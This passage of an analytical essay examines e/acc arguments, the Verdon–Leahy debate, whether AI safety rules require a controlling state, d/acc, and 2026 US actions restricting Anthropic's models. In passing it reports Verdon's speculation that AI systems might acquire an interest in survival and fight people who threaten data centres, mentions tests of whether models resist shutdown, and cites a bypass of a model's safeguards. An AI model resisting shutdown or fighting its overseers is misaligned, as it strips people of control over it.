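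| Fitness of the two halves | Variance | Mean fitness, next generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Much of Fisher's theorem no longer applies when the organisms are companies. Only inherited differences count towards the variance, but companies often differ because of luck or location, and their rivals copy them badly. Selection also reduces variety. In the example, the variance drops to about 0.19 after one generation. Freedom to experiment is supposed to provide new variety, but the theorem does not explain where new variety comes from. It also leaves out the effects of a changing environment, which is Verdon's main reason for wanting variety.

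Most importantly, fitness is not the same as benefit. A company that saves money by dumping its waste in a river may grow faster than its competitors and so be fitter in Fisher's sense. Still, many people trying different things will find some that no planner would have thought of. That is a good general reason to be careful with regulation, but it is an observation about markets, not a consequence of a theorem in genetics.

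### Mistakes that leave no survivors

Trial and error works only if somebody survives the errors. Verdon's favourite example is San Francisco's start-up scene, where investors back many risky companies and a few of the companies earn them enormous returns. When a company fails, its backers lose their money and the other companies carry on. Genetic variety protects a species in a similar way, because a disease rarely kills every variant. But an AI system that killed everyone would end all the experiments at once, including those run by careful people.

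Population growth illustrates the same point. A population that triples in each of nine generations becomes 19,683 times as large. If the next generation leaves no offspring, the population falls to zero, however high the average growth over the ten generations.

Hsu raised this objection with Verdon. He suggested that safety advocates would take as much variance as they could get if the risk of a disaster for humans were kept as low as possible. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive innovation comes from the same extreme and unpredictable events. He would be right if nobody could tell the dangerous projects from the promising ones in advance. Sometimes people can't, and a badly aimed restriction will then block valuable work without preventing a disaster. But an investor can avoid bets that would bankrupt her and still take many others, and most research in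 medicine or energy couldn't plausibly kill everyone.

He also argues that giving up on progress is dangerous because it would leave a society unable to deflect an asteroid. This is a reasonable objection to halting technology forever, but a weak one to a delay of a few years, because asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs arrive roughly once in a hundred million years.

E/acc supporters also argue that the disaster is unlikely because selection favours good outcomes. The 2022 notes predict that conscious intelligence will win, and Verdon told Hsu that markets turn self-interest into a kind of altruism. He said that today's AI systems have little or no interest in their own survival, but that if they acquire one, people who threaten to bomb data centres will give them a reason to fight. He calls this "hyperstition", a belief that helps to make itself true.

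This argument has some merit. By Verdon's account, fear of powerful AI drew talented people into the laboratories now racing to build it. But he gives no evidence that consciousness is an advantage, and his own example from biology counts against the idea that selection favours what is good for us. He says that every species has parasites and that concentrated power attracts human ones, but selection produced parasites too. Markets serve people who have something to sell or money to spend, and humans might have neither in an economy run by machines far more capable than they are.

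### The debate with Connor Leahy

Verdon defended these ideas for three hours against Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). Verdon argued for growth and adaptability and warned against over-legislation and central control by existing institutions. Leahy argued that rapid technological change makes regulation necessary. They started with whether any technology should be banned, then spent about eight minutes on leaded petrol before turning to a hypothetical way of destroying the universe. Societies banned leaded petrol after decades of use had shown what it did to people, but this kind of trial and error, which was slow and did great harm, would be impossible with a technology that destroyed the universe the first time it was used.

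Mowshowitz, who took detailed notes, thought Verdon and Leahy had remarkably similar pictures of how the world works but differed on a few points that change what one should do. In his reading, neither judged outcomes by pleasure alone. He thought Verdon asked Leahy some excellent questions, many of which had no good answer. He also noticed that Verdon admitted at least once to valuing things other than free energy and growth for their own sake. That is a large concession, because some other standard must then settle cases where growth conflicts with those other values.

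Mowshowitz's main complaint was that Verdon would say something reasonable and then something much stronger, often switching back and forth several times. He wrote that whenever Verdon said he was asking only for some modest point, a few minutes of the recording were enough to show otherwise. Mowshowitz is an opponent, but Verdon's interview with Hsu supports his complaint. In it, Verdon says that all he has been arguing for is the need to maintain variance, but he later calls more intelligence for civilisation "the ultimate good" and says that AI should have no regulation for now.

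After the debate Verdon went back to insulting people on Twitter, and he cited a remark about state force to accuse Leahy of calling for violence. He has since explained that Beff Jezos is an "instrumental character". He told Greer on Hsu's podcast that Twitter rewarded angry disagreement as much as agreement, so he took the position furthest from the prevailing Bay Area view. He could post a hundred tweets a day in that voice, whereas careful tweets found few readers. He considers this a fight for public opinion, which he believes shapes policy.

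### "Decel" as a label

The word "decel" suits that kind of fight because it sorts people only by whether they want to go faster or slower. It accurately describes what signers of the letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments want for AI. But it is misleading when people use it to suggest that the signers dislike technology in general, as Andreessen does when he equates deceleration with a wish for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death".

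The New Atlantis' *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere* describes Andreessen's manifesto as turning a dial marked "Progress" up to the maximum. Mowshowitz had used the same image months earlier in *The Dial of Progress*. He sees some truth in it and gives Covid as an example. Most of the public argument was over whether to do more or less, when the sensible course was to weigh each measure separately. Yet people slowly became more sensible about masks, surfaces and meeting outdoors, and he credits those who were willing to support the good version of a measure and oppose the stupid one. The history of technology is also hard to fit on one dial, since many countries stopped building nuclear power stations while computers kept improving. One commenter told Mowshowitz that most people already want superweapons regulated and don't think of them as part of progress.

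Many of the people called decels want to speed up most technologies. Mowshowitz describes them as mostly more in favour of technology than 95% of the public. When the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla brought up nuclear power against them, Mowshowitz replied that he, Yudkowsky and almost everyone else worried about extinction from AI strongly support it. Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* finds similar common ground between effective altruism and progress studies, a movement that studies how progress happens and how to get more of it. Both movements treat technology as the main force shaping human life.

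The label also covers people who want very different things. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to large training runs, the supporters of SB 1047 wanted safety plans and audits, and some local campaigners only want a data centre built elsewhere. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, which would speed up defensive technologies first, does not fit on a line between fast and slow. "E/acc" is too broad in the same way. Mowshowitz counted several positions under it, some much more reasonable than others, and urged people who held the reasonable ones to state them without the label.

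He also thought "e/acc or decel" was a bad choice to offer the public. The people who framed it this way assumed that nobody would pick the side with the ugly name, but he warned in 2023 that many people outside Silicon Valley would. The anger about data centres in the 2026 midterm elections suggests that he was right.

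## Whether AI safety rules require a controlling state

Andreessen argues most directly that restricting AI leads to tyranny when he discusses criminals and terrorists in his June 2023 essay for a16z. Plutonium is hard to get, he writes, but AI is "math and code" that anyone can learn from free courses, and programmers already give working versions away. He argues that stopping something so common would require a world government to monitor every computer and send "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters" to seize unauthorised chips. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* quotes a later, stronger version of the argument, in which he predicts "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined by the Communists and Fascists" of the last century.

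The argument works against a ban on all AI, because a small neural network can run on a laptop. But hardly any safety advocates have proposed such a ban. They want rules for large training runs or for the companies that make frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. These rules need very different amounts of force.

| Measure | Who must obey | What officials must monitor | What they can do if someone refuses |
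|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all AI | Anyone with a computer | Software on private machines everywhere | Search homes, seize computers, prosecute individuals |
| International halt to large training runs | Owners of large data centres, including governments | Chip sales and data centres in every capable country | Impose sanctions and, in Yudkowsky's version, bomb the data centre |
| Licences for frontier models | A small number of developers | Large training runs and safety tests | Refuse or withdraw the licence, impose fines |
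| Disclosure duties | A small number of developers | Documents and incident reports | Impose fines |

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In July, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026). Neither state's requirements give officials a reason to inspect people's personal computers.

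A licensing agency has more power, since it can stop a product before anyone uses it. American regulators have long held that power over new drugs and aircraft without watching the whole population. But an official who can refuse a licence can also demand favours for granting one, or punish a company that has annoyed the president. Published criteria and a right of appeal reduce that danger but don't remove it.

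### Chips, data centres and cheaper training

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of hardware, as well as the mathematics and code that Andreessen rightly says make up AI. SB 1047 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in a large run. At that rate, a single chip would need about 8,000 years to reach the threshold. Reaching it in three months would take about 32,000 chips and enough electricity for tens of thousands of homes.

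A site of that size is hard to hide. The most advanced chips also come almost entirely from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes them with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Governments could count the chips as they leave the factory and would not need to inspect ordinary computers.

This reply gets weaker as training requires less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved roughly every eight months. After four years at that rate, the job that took 32,000 chips would take 500. Newer chips are also faster. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy them and run the model on far less hardware than it took to train. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, spreads abilities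 further. In a July 2024 podcast quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Horowitz joked that Biden's White House had apparently never heard of distillation.

Governments can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by controlling chips, but to prevent it permanently they would have to monitor ever smaller computers. Yudkowsky accepted this in TIME, where he called for a ceiling on computing power that would fall over the years as algorithms improved. The ceiling could eventually cover machines owned by small businesses and hobbyists, and Andreessen's picture of safety rules as state control would then begin to look accurate. Safety advocates who only want time to prepare defences don't need to monitor small computers, because the first developer to reach a new ability is likely to be a large one.

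*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the rules to large AI developers instead of to particular models or uses. Regulators would need to know which companies are large, which is much easier than knowing what every computer is doing. But regulators could miss a small company that caught up while spending little.

### The charge of violence

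Andreessen writes that safety advocates are "already calling for physical violence". Yudkowsky's TIME article did call for force, but by governments, not private citizens. Governments would agree to halt large training runs, track every advanced chip sold and be willing to enforce the halt with airstrikes. Andreessen also writes of "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI", whereas Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

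That is still an extreme proposal. Yudkowsky would have allowed an attack on a country that had never joined the agreement, which is an act of war rather than ordinary law enforcement. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is small has good reason to be appalled. But it is one man's proposal, and people did not endorse it by signing the pause letter or supporting SB 1047.

Verdon attacked Connor Leahy after their debate for a much milder remark. Leahy had appealed to the state's monopoly on force, an idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined a state by its successful claim to decide who may legitimately use force in its territory. If Leahy's appeal counts as a call for violence, so does support for any law. Andreessen's own answer to the misuse of AI is to have hackers and terrorists dealt with by the police and courts, which rely on the same monopoly.

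### Rules on what AI may say

Andreessen also thinks rules on speech can lead to state control. He accepts that every platform will restrict some content, such as child pornography, but he calls the slippery slope to wider censorship "an inevitability". He thinks the stakes are higher with AI because people will use it to deal with schools, hospitals and the government. In remarks that Hot Air (2024) quotes, he warned that a politically controlled AI in that role would create a "China-style social credit system nightmare".

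Fortune (2023) noted that Andreessen's June essay gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. A slippery slope toward such censorship also isn't inevitable. Andreessen's essay allows for exceptions in social media, and Elon Musk reversed many of Twitter's moderation decisions after buying the company.

A more basic objection is that Andreessen treats content moderation and extinction risk as one issue. A law that makes developers test whether their models can help build a bioweapon or resist being shut down does not require the state to take a position on hate speech. Andreessen knows that the people worried about extinction differ from those focused on content moderation, since he describes the first group as frustrated that others had taken over their vocabulary. Yet he offers the speech argument as a reason to distrust both groups.

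Safety rules could still help a state control what models say. Developers can use the same training methods to make a model refuse to give instructions for making a weapon or refuse to criticise a president, and an agency that approves models before release could pressure them to do either. The clearest American case so far of government pressure over what models say came from the administration Andreessen supported. In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". The order applied only to government purchases, but it gave officials a say in what counts as neutral, and its purpose was unrelated to preventing human extinction.

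### A "Second Amendment for AI" and d/acc

To counter concentrated power, Verdon proposes a "Second Amendment for AI", which the magazine Reason covered in 2025. The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to keep and bear arms, and many of its defenders value it as a check on tyranny. Verdon wants individuals to have a similar right to own and run AI, so that a government or a few large companies cannot have all of it.

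A right to own AI models would protect people against some abuses. Someone with her own model does not have to trust a company's filters or let the company read her questions. But her model would not match the power of a state with a hundred thousand chips, just as a rifle does not match an air force. The analogy with gun rights also has a limit, because the Second Amendment does not give anyone a right to nuclear weapons. If a future model could help one person start a pandemic, giving everyone a copy would make public safety depend on the restraint of the least stable owner.

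Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, starts from that problem. In November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he proposed d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filtration and software that is hard to hack. He argues that this supports freedom because people who can defend themselves have less need of a powerful protector. Switzerland's mountains, for example, helped its people keep their independence.

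Defence may not be enough against a system that is much more capable than its defenders. In January 2025 Buterin suggested first making AI users, deployers and developers liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received new signatures every week from several international bodies. The signatures would unlock every chip or none, so these bodies could pause everyone but could not favour particular users. This would be a powerful central switch, but much harder to abuse than a licensing office. Someone would still have to stop manufacturers from selling chips without this control.

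Buterin and Verdon debated whether AI progress can or should be steered, and the risks of concentrated power, on a podcast that a16z posted in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Both men distrust governments and giant companies, and both favour open source. Verdon relies mainly on spreading powerful AI among many people so that nobody can dominate them. Buterin thinks it matters which capabilities spread first, because widespread access to offensive tools could endanger everyone and lead frightened people to accept a strong central authority. He would also accept temporary limits on computing, which the right to own and run AI that Verdon supports seems to rule out.

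### The argument from liberty

Some supporters of regulation think rules now would protect freedom, because frightened governments take powers that they would never get in ordinary times. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. If someone used AI to kill a million people, voters would probably accept controls on computing far harsher than any licence. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) make a version of this argument about cyberattacks in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, contrasting careful rules that people can contest today with indiscriminate ones that officials write in a panic later.

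The argument's weak point is that an agency set up in calm times could also make a crackdown easier, because its staff would already have lists of data centres and the legal power to close them. The argument therefore supports narrow rules with limits written into them, not every rule that might prevent a disaster.

Another argument is that even a minimal state, which does little beyond protecting people from force, theft and fraud, may stop someone from imposing a deadly risk on others without their consent, such as by playing Russian roulette with a neighbour's head. The philosopher Robert Nozick, the best-known defender of such a state, accepted that it could forbid some risky acts, as long as it compensated people whom the ban seriously disadvantaged. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths, and almost none of the eight billion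 have agreed to the risk.

How much this proves depends on the probability of harm, which the two sides dispute. People impose tiny risks on strangers whenever they drive, and few think a free society should forbid driving. Andreessen would add that delaying AI also kills people, by holding up new medicines. A strict libertarian can reply that killing people violates their rights, while failing to invent a cure does not. Andreessen can't easily dismiss risks to bystanders as outside the state's responsibility, since he calls deaths from delayed AI a form of murder.

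### What Biden's officials said

Andreessen says he heard a plan for state control from Biden administration officials. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials he met in Washington that spring had told him not to fund AI start-ups, because the government would allow only two or three large companies, which it would control and shield from competition. He said that when he objected that the mathematics was already public, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War. He told Weiss that he was partly paraphrasing. He also said the meetings led him to endorse Trump.

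In the July 2024 podcast, Horowitz gave a milder account of the White House's view, saying officials believed that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". That is a forecast about cost, whereas Andreessen later described a threat. The partners may have withheld the more serious claims until after the election, or they may have exaggerated the story later. They also complained in July that Biden would not meet them, though they had met his chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary.

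Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, did not recognise the policy when Ezra Klein asked him about the claim on a New York Times podcast in March 2025, though he did not deny the claim word for word. He recalled meeting Andreessen once and hearing his concerns about start-ups, and pointed to the administration's efforts to encourage competition.

The public record fits Buchanan's account better. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests, but not to obtain a licence, and in July 2024 his Commerce Department advised against restricting open models. In his last week in office, however, the department issued rules controlling exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The government's role was growing, but it had no public policy of forbidding start-ups.

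Trump's platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and he did so on his first day back in office. The partners had discussed the promise with him over dinner. Horowitz also recalled him saying that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win" against China.

### The federal interventions of 2026

Andreessen's own plan asks the government to help Western AI defeat China's. That gives officials a reason to decide who may use the technology, as they do with weapons. It also makes a company's refusal to cooperate look disloyal. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and its relationship with the government broke down, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders*. Anthropic supports safety regulation, but in that dispute it resisted giving the state more power.

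In May the White House prepared an executive order on testing frontier models and invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning and reportedly raised the concern that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement. Trump said he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China.

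Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it; the draft had allowed 90. They may also work with officials to select those partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

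The voluntary arrangement soon became compulsory. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

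Officials used export controls, which predate the June order. They sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs permission for particular exports. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, says the apparent triggers were a way around the model's safeguards and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Bailey points out that less capable models that had been public since October 2025 had the same weakness. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so the interventions were not just a punishment for Anthropic.

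Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration had created an involuntary licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) reported that executives who had backed deregulation called the crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but by mid-July officials had still not publicly explained why they had imposed or removed them.

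One explanation is that opponents of formal rules left a gap, which officials filled with improvised orders. On 26 May, more than two weeks before the letter to Anthropic, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would use whatever it could put together quickly, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Under a law with published standards, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix and where to appeal, though the decision might not have been better.

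The rival explanation is that AI companies provoked the crackdown by frightening people. Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to achieve regulatory capture. In April 2026 the company kept an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and a government that hears such a warning may well act on it. Officials restricted Fable 5 but not weaker models with the same flaw, which fits this explanation and concern about Fable 5's greater abilities equally well. Transformer argues that any government, whatever its ideology, must respond to sufficiently capable models. Either fear or capability could explain why officials acted, but the lack of a legal process better explains why they used a private letter.

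By September the administration had returned to its earlier position. After Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives called for slower development, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary controls (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The 308-word agreement asks companies to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress (ABC News, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told ABC News that the agreement was "no substitute for hard law".

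In October, founders and investors at events organised by Andreessen's firm praised the government's support for the industry. The lack of binding rules also suits Verdon, who wants none for now. But existing export law still allows restrictions like those in June, and whether officials use it again depends largely on the president.
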